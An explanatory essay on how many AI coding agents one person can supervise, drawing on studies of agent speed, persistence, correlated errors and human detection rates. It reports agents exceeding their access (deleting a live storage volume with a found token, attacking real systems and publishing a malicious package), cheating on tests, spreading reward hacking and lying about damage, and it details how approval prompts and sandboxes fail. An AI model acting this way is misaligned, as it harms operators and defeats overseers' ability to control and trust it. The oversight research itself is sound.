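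*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) advises managers to look beyond the job titles in a product's "team" of agents and ask concrete questions, such as what evidence passes from one agent to another. Two agents called "developer" and "tester" may provide little real checking if the tester sees only the developer's summary.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply the same theory to delegating work to agents. They argue that the right span depends on the task and on how much reliability matters compared with cost. Work that is hard to verify, such as open-ended research, needs either a highly trusted agent or a lot of human labour to check it, and irreversible actions need stricter controls than reversible ones. By that standard, one person could supervise many agents that draft emails but far fewer that send them.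 They give no number, but they consider it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors, which means that decades of research on managers have not settled the question.

A new field called Agent Management Science uses management research to make teams of agents perform better. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 1 December 2026) reports an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 research-level mathematics problems. Agents working independently solved 35 percent of them, and a team of four solved 57 percent. The researchers then designed an organisation that solved 78 percent by working in phases, exploring several approaches and having a team of agents check each promising answer.

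The improvement came from avoiding something like groupthink. Left to themselves, collaborating agents tended to settle on one line of reasoning too early and stay with it. The researchers also ran a test on a set of tasks called ProgramLab, organising the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. Which structure worked better depended on the task, as contingency theory would predict, and the better one gained up to 13 percentage points.

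The three results correspond to 8, 13 and 18 problems solved out of 23, so the exact percentages could easily change on another set. The gap between 8 and 18 is large enough to suggest that organisation matters a great deal. Good organisation may also help supervisors, since a team that makes fewer mistakes leaves fewer for a person to find.

Lattimer and colleagues also point out that people can roll agents back, replay their work and try a different path, which no manager can do with an employee. That could make it much easier to find out why something went wrong.

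All these results measure how well the agents performed, not how well anyone supervised them. The best arrangement still failed on five of the 23 problems, and the experiment did not test whether a human supervisor could have identified those five.

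## How do agents' speed, persistence and shared errors change the comparison?

Anaesthetists and managers supervise people who work at human speed, need sleep and rarely all make the same mistake on the same day. AI agents differ on each point, and most of the differences lower the number that one person can supervise. A few raise it, because a supervisor can do things to an agent that are impossible with a person, such as freezing it halfway through a job.

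### Writing faster than anyone can read

Coding agents write about 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, and an adult reads about 5. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, put these figures side by side, but took them from other work. The writing speeds come from Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, who logged about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for their own daily work. The median was 46.8 tokens a second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex. The reading speed goes back to a 2019 review by Marc Brysbaert, which estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. Long and colleagues assumed 0.75 words per token:

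238 words / 60 seconds / 0.75 = 5.3 tokens a second

If an agent writes 40 tokens a second, one person can read 13 percent of its output. A person with three such agents can read about 4 percent of what they write.

Those percentages apply only while the model is writing, and an agent also spends time waiting for tests and other tools to finish. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the average request took 4.3 minutes and produced about 4,800 tokens (total output divided by the number of requests), which would take 15 minutes to read. So a person could read over a quarter of one agent's output while it worked, or about a tenth of the output of three. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of 3,200 words per task, which would take 13 minutes to read, so the 15-minute estimate is probably about right.

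A careful supervisor would also want to read the files and test results that the agent read, which brings the total reading time to around 50 minutes per request. The supervisor couldn't read the agent's reasoning, because both tools store it in encrypted form. Reasoning made up about two fifths of what Codex wrote.

People who try to keep up with an agent's output may stop taking it in. *From Tokens to Structure* (2026) studied how people watch code appear on a screen. One participant described trying to keep up but "not actually processing the code", and others preferred to wait until the code was finished and read it at their own pace.

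Attending physicians don't read everything a medical resident thinks or writes either, so reading an eighth of the output is not a failure in itself. The bigger problem is that agents keep working while the supervisor reads. In the four minutes a supervisor spends reading two pages, an average agent in Zhu and colleagues' data makes about ten more tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file.

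The PocketOS deletion was even faster. Aquino reports that it took nine seconds, about the time it takes to read 36 words, and that Crane was at the computer watching. Crane realised something was wrong when texts arrived about systems going down. Live watching failed here with one experienced developer and one agent, and a lower ratio of agents to humans would not have helped.

### Long jobs and long nights

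The non-profit METR measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's latest finding that public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours, meaning they complete half of the tasks that would take a skilled person that long. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares this person to a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. The 27 hours are the person's working time, and the agent may finish much faster.

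Longer jobs mean fewer interruptions, which raises fan-out. But the supervisor then receives more than three working days of work at once, with a 50% chance that it is wrong. Someone who gives four agents a job of that size each should expect two to fail. METR could tell which attempts had failed because its tasks had answers that could be checked, but many real jobs don't.

The 27 hours may also be a poor guide to everyday work. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that systematic errors in the human times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, for tasks models complete 80 percent of the time, estimates based on METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as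 Google's. Models are also weaker at work that requires judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful. On messy work, agents are likely to need help much sooner than supervisors would expect from the 27-hour figure.

Agents can also work at night and on weekends. A supervisor who works 40 of the week's 168 hours is absent for 76 percent of the time an always-running agent is active. If an agent starts a 34-hour run at 9 a.m. on Monday, it finishes at 7 p.m. on Tuesday, and a supervisor who works from nine to five is there for less than half of it.

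Hospitals deal with this by paying people to work at night. Keeping one supervisor on duty at all hours takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so a company that wanted one supervisor for every four agents around the clock would need about one employee per agent. The cheaper alternatives are to stop the agents when the supervisor goes home or to give them only work that can safely wait until morning for review.

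### Agents that press on

A resident who finds the drug cabinet locked will usually ask somebody for the key. The agent at PocketOS instead looked for another credential and found an access token that gave it full control over the company's storage, including the power to delete. It deleted a volume that had the same name in the staging and live environments. The deletion required no confirmation, and the explicit safety rules Crane had given the agent did not prevent it.

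In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models kept going for much longer, in runs of between about 10 and 34 hours. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. They were told they had no internet access, but the environment was misconfigured, and they attacked real systems.

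Claude Mythos 5 set out to plant a harmful software package on PyPI, a public website that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to use credentials for payment companies and to find cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database.

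Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a simulation. Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real, but the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this recklessness, meaning a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when that could cause harm. Another model stopped once it identified its target as real, but that may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

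These incidents may not be representative. The models had been told to carry out a cyberattack, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while its successors did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but the PocketOS agent, which also used a Claude model, was doing an ordinary job.

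Many agents also fail to notice the harm they have done. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the agent's reaction was clear, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 percent of cases, apologised in 21 percent and lied about what had happened in 11 percent. People are more likely to post about shocking cases, so these percentages may not apply to agents' mistakes in general.

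Persistence most reduces the number of agents one person can safely supervise when that person waits for agents to ask for help. An attending physician can leave a resident alone partly because a worried resident calls. A supervisor who can't count on agents to do the same has to check more often or block dangerous actions in advance. Letting agents give up on a task also helps. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

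### When all the agents make the same mistake

Suppose 20 agents each have a 5 percent chance of causing a serious problem on any given day, for an average of one problem a day. If the agents fail independently, more than three problems arise on fewer than 2 percent of days. If they are copies of one model that all fail in the same situation, the supervisor could see no problems for 19 days and then 20 at once. The average is the same, but a supervisor with time for two or three problems a day would cope well with the independent failures and be overwhelmed by the simultaneous ones.

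Shared errors also make it less useful to compare agents' answers. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of *r*, averaging the answers of *n* agents reduces the error only as much as averaging this number of independent ones:

equivalent independent agents = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If their errors are uncorrelated, 100 agents count as 100 independent ones. They count as about nine if the correlation is 0.1 and about two if it is 0.5. These correlations are only examples, and the real figure will differ between models and tasks. But even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit of asking many agents, and a mistake they all make will look like agreement.

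One incident that Anthropic assessed shows how copies of a model can make the same mistake. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7, with no contact between them, attacked the same real company, which shared a name with the fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.

Agents that do have contact can spread bad behaviour such as reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated.

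Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with no shared record, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. A supervisor who catches one agent cheating should therefore check every agent that saw its work, and replacing those agents with fresh ones may work better than correcting them.

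Using different models would reduce shared errors, but probably not eliminate them. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. The models took the same kind of shortcut, though not necessarily on the same task.

One advantage of shared errors is that a supervisor who finds a mistake in one agent's work knows what to look for in the rest, and can change the instructions for all of them at once, while an attending physician would have to talk to each resident. But new instructions don't always work. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks each. Strict warnings cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more when warned.

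### How many problems a hundred runs create

The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, each repeated five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

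The table uses rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from Faisal, and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker. The last column assumes the supervisor finds every cheat and needs 20 minutes to correct each one.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Cheats in 100 runs | Time to put them right |
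|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | about 1 | 16 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 4 | 1.4 hours |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 8 | 2.7 hours |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 19 | 6.2 hours |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 51 | 17 hours |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 63 | 21 hours |

If ten agents each complete ten runs in a day, the same supervisor would spend a quarter of an hour dealing with the agents' cheating with the best model and two and a half working days with the worst. A ratio of agents to supervisors that one company has tested with one model is therefore a poor guide for another company, and may stop being valid when the first company switches models.

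The rates may not carry over to everyday work. A test of cheating needs tasks on which cheating is possible, and many real jobs may offer no tempting shortcut. The test also covers only one kind of failure. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. Of these, 6 percent involved reward hacking, 17 percent involved destructive actions, and 43 percent involved agents that did more than the user wanted. The site rated about four in five incidents as doing little or no lasting damage and 3.4 percent as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and an AI model sorted them, so the percentages are rough. Still, a supervisor who picks the model that cheats least may not get the one least likely to delete a database.

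### Logs, pausing, sandboxes and undo

Coding agents keep a timestamped record of every command, result and file change. A supervisor can read or search it later, or have software search it, so one person can at least investigate many more agents than they could watch live. Anthropic found the fourth of its incidents, which dated from January 2026, by reviewing transcripts in August.

Complete logs still have to be read or searched well. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed that incident. A later search covered 481 million and found no further cases as serious. Even people who read logs regularly feel they miss things. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners mostly understood agents through outputs, file changes and logs, and were less sure about what happened behind the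 scenes.

The ability to pause agents may be a supervisor's biggest advantage. A supervisor with two agents in trouble can stop both between steps and deal with them one at a time, whereas an anaesthetist with emergencies in two rooms can't pause either patient. Many of the overlapping emergencies that limit anaesthetists therefore become only delays for someone supervising agents. But the pause has to come before the damage, and a person needs more than nine seconds to notice a problem, understand it and react. Pausing therefore works best when the agent stops by default before certain actions.

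A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files and systems an agent can reach. If it works, even a reckless agent can damage only what is inside, and the supervisor can safely leave it unwatched for longer. Anthropic's incidents happened because a supposedly closed environment was connected to the internet. Zhong and colleagues describe a more everyday weakness. Sandboxes often block legitimate work, such as building or testing a program, and the software then offers to run the command outside the sandbox. After enough of these offers, some users turn the sandbox off. Even when a sandbox works, an agent can delete valuable files that it is allowed to use.

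Being able to undo agents' actions could also let one person supervise more of them, since a supervisor who can reverse a mistake doesn't have to catch it immediately. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three it did not, but the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS while needing less input from users.

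Without such a system, many mistakes are permanent. In the public reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user had recovered the data, 40 percent of the losses were at least partly unrecoverable. A file system can only undo changes to files, so it can't unsend an email or make a leaked password secret again. YoloFS could not have reversed the PocketOS deletion, because the agent sent that command to an outside storage provider. But YoloFS might have stopped the agent from reading the file that contained the token.

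### Converting a human ratio

One way to compare agents with residents is to count decisions. Suppose an attending can supervise four residents, and an agent does a resident's eight-hour day of work in one hour. Four agents then make as many decisions per hour as 32 residents. Supervising them is the same amount of work as supervising four residents only if seven in eight of the decisions that would have taken an attending's time no longer need a person.

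The same reasoning gives a general formula:

agents per supervisor = 4 / (speed × share of decisions that still need the supervisor)

The table shows the results for three speeds, each relative to a resident's speed. The share is relative to the decisions that would have taken up the attending's time.

| Decisions that no longer need the supervisor | As fast as a resident | 8 times as fast | 24 times as fast |
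|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Half | 8 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Seven in eight | 32 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 95% | 80 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 400 | 50 | 17 |

A person who must review every decision can't keep up with even one fast agent. If agents work at eight times a resident's speed, one person can supervise 10 of them by skipping 95 percent of decisions, or 50 by skipping 99 percent. Small disagreements about which decisions are safe to skip can therefore produce very different ratios.

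All of this depends on several assumptions:

- **The starting ratio is safe.** Four is a convenient number from Medicare's payment rules. The anaesthesia data suggest that some harm begins below it.
- **Agents are eight times as fast.** This is an example. The real figure depends on the job and could be much higher or lower.
- **Each decision takes the supervisor equally long.** An agent's decision could take longer, because the supervisor has to reconstruct what the agent was doing, or less time, if the log is clear.
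- **Agents are as reliable as residents.** If they make twice as many mistakes, the supervisor has more to put right and the ratio should be lower.
- **The agents stop when the supervisor leaves.** If they run all week and the supervisor works 40 hours, 97 percent of decisions have to do without a person, instead of seven in eight.

Zhu and colleagues' speed measurements allow a rough check that doesn't depend on residents. The average request involved 10.8 tool calls in 4.3 minutes, so four agents working without a break would make about 600 calls an hour. A supervisor who spends 70 percent of that hour reviewing calls, at one minute each, can examine 42. That leaves 93 percent unexamined, which is close to the seven in eight from the other method. Many of those calls only read a file, so most of them probably don't need a supervisor.

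The conversion keeps the supervisor's workload constant, but not the number of mistakes that get through. Suppose each resident makes 100 decisions a day that need the attending. Four agents working eight times as fast would make 3,200. The supervisor would still review 400 of them, and the other 2,800 would go ahead unreviewed. If one in 1,000 of those contained a serious mistake, there would be nearly three a day. Limiting them to one per month of 20 working days would require a rate of no more than one in 56,000 unreviewed decisions.

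## How often do people catch an agent's mistake?

In that last calculation, the 400 decisions a day that the supervisor reviewed would include eight serious mistakes a month. A supervisor who catches 90 percent of mistakes would stop about seven of them, while one who catches 13.6 percent would stop about one.

Anthropic measured the lower rate in an experiment it published in August 2026. Other researchers have found higher rates, but in experiments where mistakes were much more common.

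### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment where an agent asked for permission before it acted. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command didn't run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

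Only 143 of them blocked the command. Anthropic also tried the same commands on Claude Code's AI reviewer, a model that checks each action before it runs. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The table, calculated from Anthropic's totals, shows how often the two agreed.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| AI reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 |

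The testers caught six of the 116 commands that got past the AI reviewer. Adding these testers as a second check after the AI reviewer would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but it could also reflect differences between testers, since each saw only one dangerous command. Those who click quickly may have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner and been careless from the start. In everyday use, where most prompts are probably harmless, people reject 3 percent of all permission prompts. Late in a session, testers were therefore hardly more likely to block a dangerous command than ordinary users are to reject a typical one.

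Because each person had only one chance to catch a dangerous command, the 13.6 percent could mean that everybody catches about one in seven, or that about one person in seven catches nearly all of them. Choosing better supervisors would help a company only in the second case, where it could find the people who are good at this and put them in charge of its agents.

The test environment probably made the testers less careful than developers are with their own work. They had no database to lose, and they didn't know the project well enough to recognise that a particular folder mattered. Knowing about the evaluation could have made some testers try harder and led others to assume that nobody would let a paid study do any damage. But the test commands were clearly dangerous, and many real ones are harder to judge. Developers working on their own projects could easily catch two or three times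 as many dangerous commands and still approve most of them.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, since it was announcing that the AI reviewer would become the default. It didn't report how often the testers or the AI reviewer blocked harmless commands in the experiment. Without that rate, the 89 percent is hard to interpret, because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100 percent and be useless. The 13.6 percent doesn't have this problem, because blocking too much can't produce a low score.

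Evidence from real projects supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4 percent of those where the AI reviewer checked them. But users chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval on may be doing riskier work.

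Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because someone who reviews five commands a week, and knows that each could take down the company's website, is in a very different position from a tester at the fifty-first prompt of the day.

### When there is more to catch

An approval prompt can also leave out information the reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

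Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to decide whether to approve 12 agent requests each, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary approval prompt, people approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. When they could also see the original instructions, the exact details of the action and a full log of the earlier steps, they approved 32.5 percent. When the display arranged the same facts to show what the action would lead to, they approved 24 percent, although the improvement over the plain log could be due to chance.

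Reviewers took longer to decide when they had more to read, with a median of 16 seconds for the ordinary prompt and 39 seconds for the full log. At those speeds, a person reviewing without interruption could get through about 220 requests an hour with the ordinary prompt or 93 with the full log. Raising the detection rate from 45 percent to 67.5 percent would therefore cut the number of agents that person could keep up with by more than half.

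People without a software background did somewhat better on everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each decision and let through 40 percent of the actions that went beyond the request.

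Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome even if they had not asked for it. Leaving that action out, people approved 32 percent of the rest, which included reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had referred to them, including all seven that went too far. They approved 46 percent of the seven, so having fewer prompts did not make people stricter. (The whole study took about 11 minutes, too short for much fatigue to build up.)

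Reviewing finished code is a different task that gives people more time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six small Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a bug that the automatic checks did not reveal. Although the programmers were told in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, they found and fixed the hidden bug in only 28 of 71 cases (39 percent).

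| Experiment | Who reviewed | Bad cases among those reviewed | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | one per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | hidden bugs in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 68% |

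The lowest rate comes from the experiment in which bad actions were rarest. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the tasks differ too much. An unwanted lounge pass is easier to recognise than a dangerous shell command. But in how often they act badly, real agents are much closer to the first row than to the others, since people would stop using an agent if half of its requests were unsafe.

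### Why rare mistakes get through

Psychologists studying radar operators in the 1940s found that people miss more signals the longer they watch. Later studies found that people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In searches modelled on airport baggage screening, people who have found nothing for a long time start to expect nothing and move on to the next bag sooner.

In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on two related failures, both of which get worse when a machine is reliable. Complacency means checking a machine less closely than its reliability justifies, and automation bias means overlooking a problem the machine does not flag or following its advice when that advice is wrong. They found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for people's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure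 it.

Someone supervising one agent with nothing else to do might stay fairly alert. With six agents, each one draws attention away from the other five. This is probably the best reason to expect the detection rate to fall as the number of agents rises, even if the supervisor in theory has enough time to read everything.

It also means that a better agent can have a worse supervisor. Suppose one agent makes a serious mistake in one action out of 20 and its supervisor catches 60 percent of them. In 1,000 actions, 20 mistakes get through. A second agent errs in one action out of 200, but its supervisor has stopped expecting trouble and catches only 15 percent, so about four get through. The second agent is still the safer choice, but it is only about five times as safe, although it makes a tenth as many mistakes. (All of these numbers are invented.)

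A visible failure can restore people's attention for a short time. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, some tasks had an obvious bug that made the automatic checks fail. Programmers who met a hidden bug in the next task caught it in 12 of 24 cases, but when a task with correct code came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. A single uneventful task may therefore be enough for people to relax again. However, those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, and hidden bugs were no easier to catch overall after an obvious failure than before one.

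The programmers rarely realised that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the hidden bug in, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Their sense of how thoroughly they had checked was a better indicator than their confidence of whether they had caught the bug. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the bug, compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Advanced Python programmers caught 57 percent of hidden bugs and beginners caught 17 percent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

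All of these mistakes were accidental, at least from the reviewer's point of view. An agent that hides its actions is presumably harder to catch. Hossain and colleagues cite 2026 research in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

### Plans and commands

According to Anthropic, the same users who approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes. They are willing to say no, and they do so 13 times as often when the agent asks about an approach as when it asks about a single command.

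People miss some of an agent's mistakes partly because they know more about what they want than about how the agent should do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. A shop owner can tell that a plan for a refund page leaves out partial refunds, but may not know whether a command that changes a folder's permissions is safe.

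Developers' reasons for stepping in fit this explanation. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-five percent said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54 percent because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive command. But dangerous commands are also rarer than misunderstandings, which may explain much of the gap.

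Permission prompts are often hard to judge, even for an expert. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to approve running a Python setup script. It looks routine, but the script could contain any instructions, and the prompt doesn't show them. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 incidents they collected. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the prompt had not shown what the command would do (some incidents involved both).

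Reviewing plans is therefore probably a better use of a supervisor's attention than approving every command. But the 39 percent rejection rate doesn't show how many bad plans people catch. A user may reject a plan only because they have thought of something better, and the agent can simply write another. Nobody seems to have planted a serious flaw in an agent's plan and counted how many users noticed it.

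An agent can also take a terrible action while carrying out a good plan. A plan to fix the credential mismatch at PocketOS probably wouldn't have included deleting a storage volume, because the agent decided to do that while working on the fix. Someone who approves plans but doesn't review commands would need another way to stop such an action.

Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without a close look. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61 percent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Deleted files and leaked passwords may leave no trace in the finished code, so these developers could review the code well and still miss the worst thing the agent did.

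Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. In June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### Do experienced users monitor better or check less?

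Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the figures behind the drift towards looser supervision. The share of sessions without any approvals rose from about 20 percent among people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times to over 40 percent among those with 750 sessions. Interruptions rose as well, from 5 percent of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9 percent among experienced ones. (A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

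Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign of active monitoring, while The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical. Both interpretations fit the data, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still did not interrupt 91 percent of turns.

People who had simply turned off approval prompts would also be expected to interrupt more often. Users who approve every action can stop the agent by rejecting a request, but without prompts they can stop it only by interrupting. If a turn brings three prompts and the user rejects 3 percent of prompts, rejections stop the agent in about 9 percent of turns, in addition to any interruptions. Turning off the prompts removes those stops, and four extra interruptions per 100 turns would replace fewer than half of them. The figure of three prompts is invented,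 and many experienced users still approve actions by hand, so this is only a reason for doubt.

The reasons people gave for interrupting don't show how often they caught a mistake. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much, at 17 percent. Some of those corrections may have prevented damage, but others were surely about style. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may be doing harder tasks, which need more input, and that new users approve each action partly because that was the default setting.

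People were also less involved in harder work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87 percent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step is less practical, even though review by an experienced person would be most useful on these tasks.

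On balance, the data show that experienced users check fewer individual actions, but not whether they make up for it by watching. Anthropic would need to compare the share of harmful actions that experienced and less experienced users stopped. Mistakes are also easier to catch in software, since people can run the code and see whether it works. There is no such test for an agent that drafts contracts or manages patients' records, so a supervisor who steps in only when something looks wrong may not notice a mistake for a long time.

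### Less work, but tiring work

Most developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said agents had reduced their workload (83 percent) and the mental effort their tasks required (72 percent). Yet 63 percent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both a reduced workload and at least five activities this demanding. Understanding code they had not written was the most demanding activity, closely followed by keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents.

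*Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) gives a plausible reason. The engineers it describes spent their effort judging several plausible options, discarding most of them and asking the AI to try again. Each round required them to switch attention and added to their fatigue. Writing code by hand is slower, but it includes routine work during which a person can recover. An agent takes over that routine work, so its supervisor has to make one judgement after another.

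Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 34 percent said they had become less careful over time, and 21 percent said they approved requests by default. Just under half believed that they read requests carefully. Some of them are probably mistaken, since the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues were confident about code that contained bugs.

Knowing about the risks does not seem to make people more careful. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The most likely explanation is that heavy users hear about more incidents and face more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Training that only warns supervisors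 about disasters may therefore achieve very little.

These surveys measure how people feel and what they say they do. They can't show how much fatigue lowers the detection rate, or how many hours of supervision are too many. The respondents had also kept using agents, so the surveys may have missed people who stopped because they found supervision unbearable.

### Nobody has varied the number of agents

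No published experiment appears to have given some people one agent and others four or eight, and then counted the dangerous actions each group missed. Robotics researchers varied the number of machines but mostly measured whether the machines kept working. Researchers studying AI agents have measured missed mistakes, but with one agent at a time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a broader gap, in that most research on human oversight of AI is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

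In the field study *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a scientist worked with a lead agent and a group of other agents on three real experiments. The scientist caught 12 percent of the other agents' errors in the first two experiments and 26 percent in the third. These figures aren't directly comparable to the 13.6 percent detection rate, because the agents also corrected one another, which left fewer errors for the scientist to catch. The scientist was particularly useful for checking whether results made physical sense, while agents often found problems in code and logs. With only three experiments and no comparison with a smaller team, the study can't show whether the scientist would have caught more errors with fewer agents to follow.

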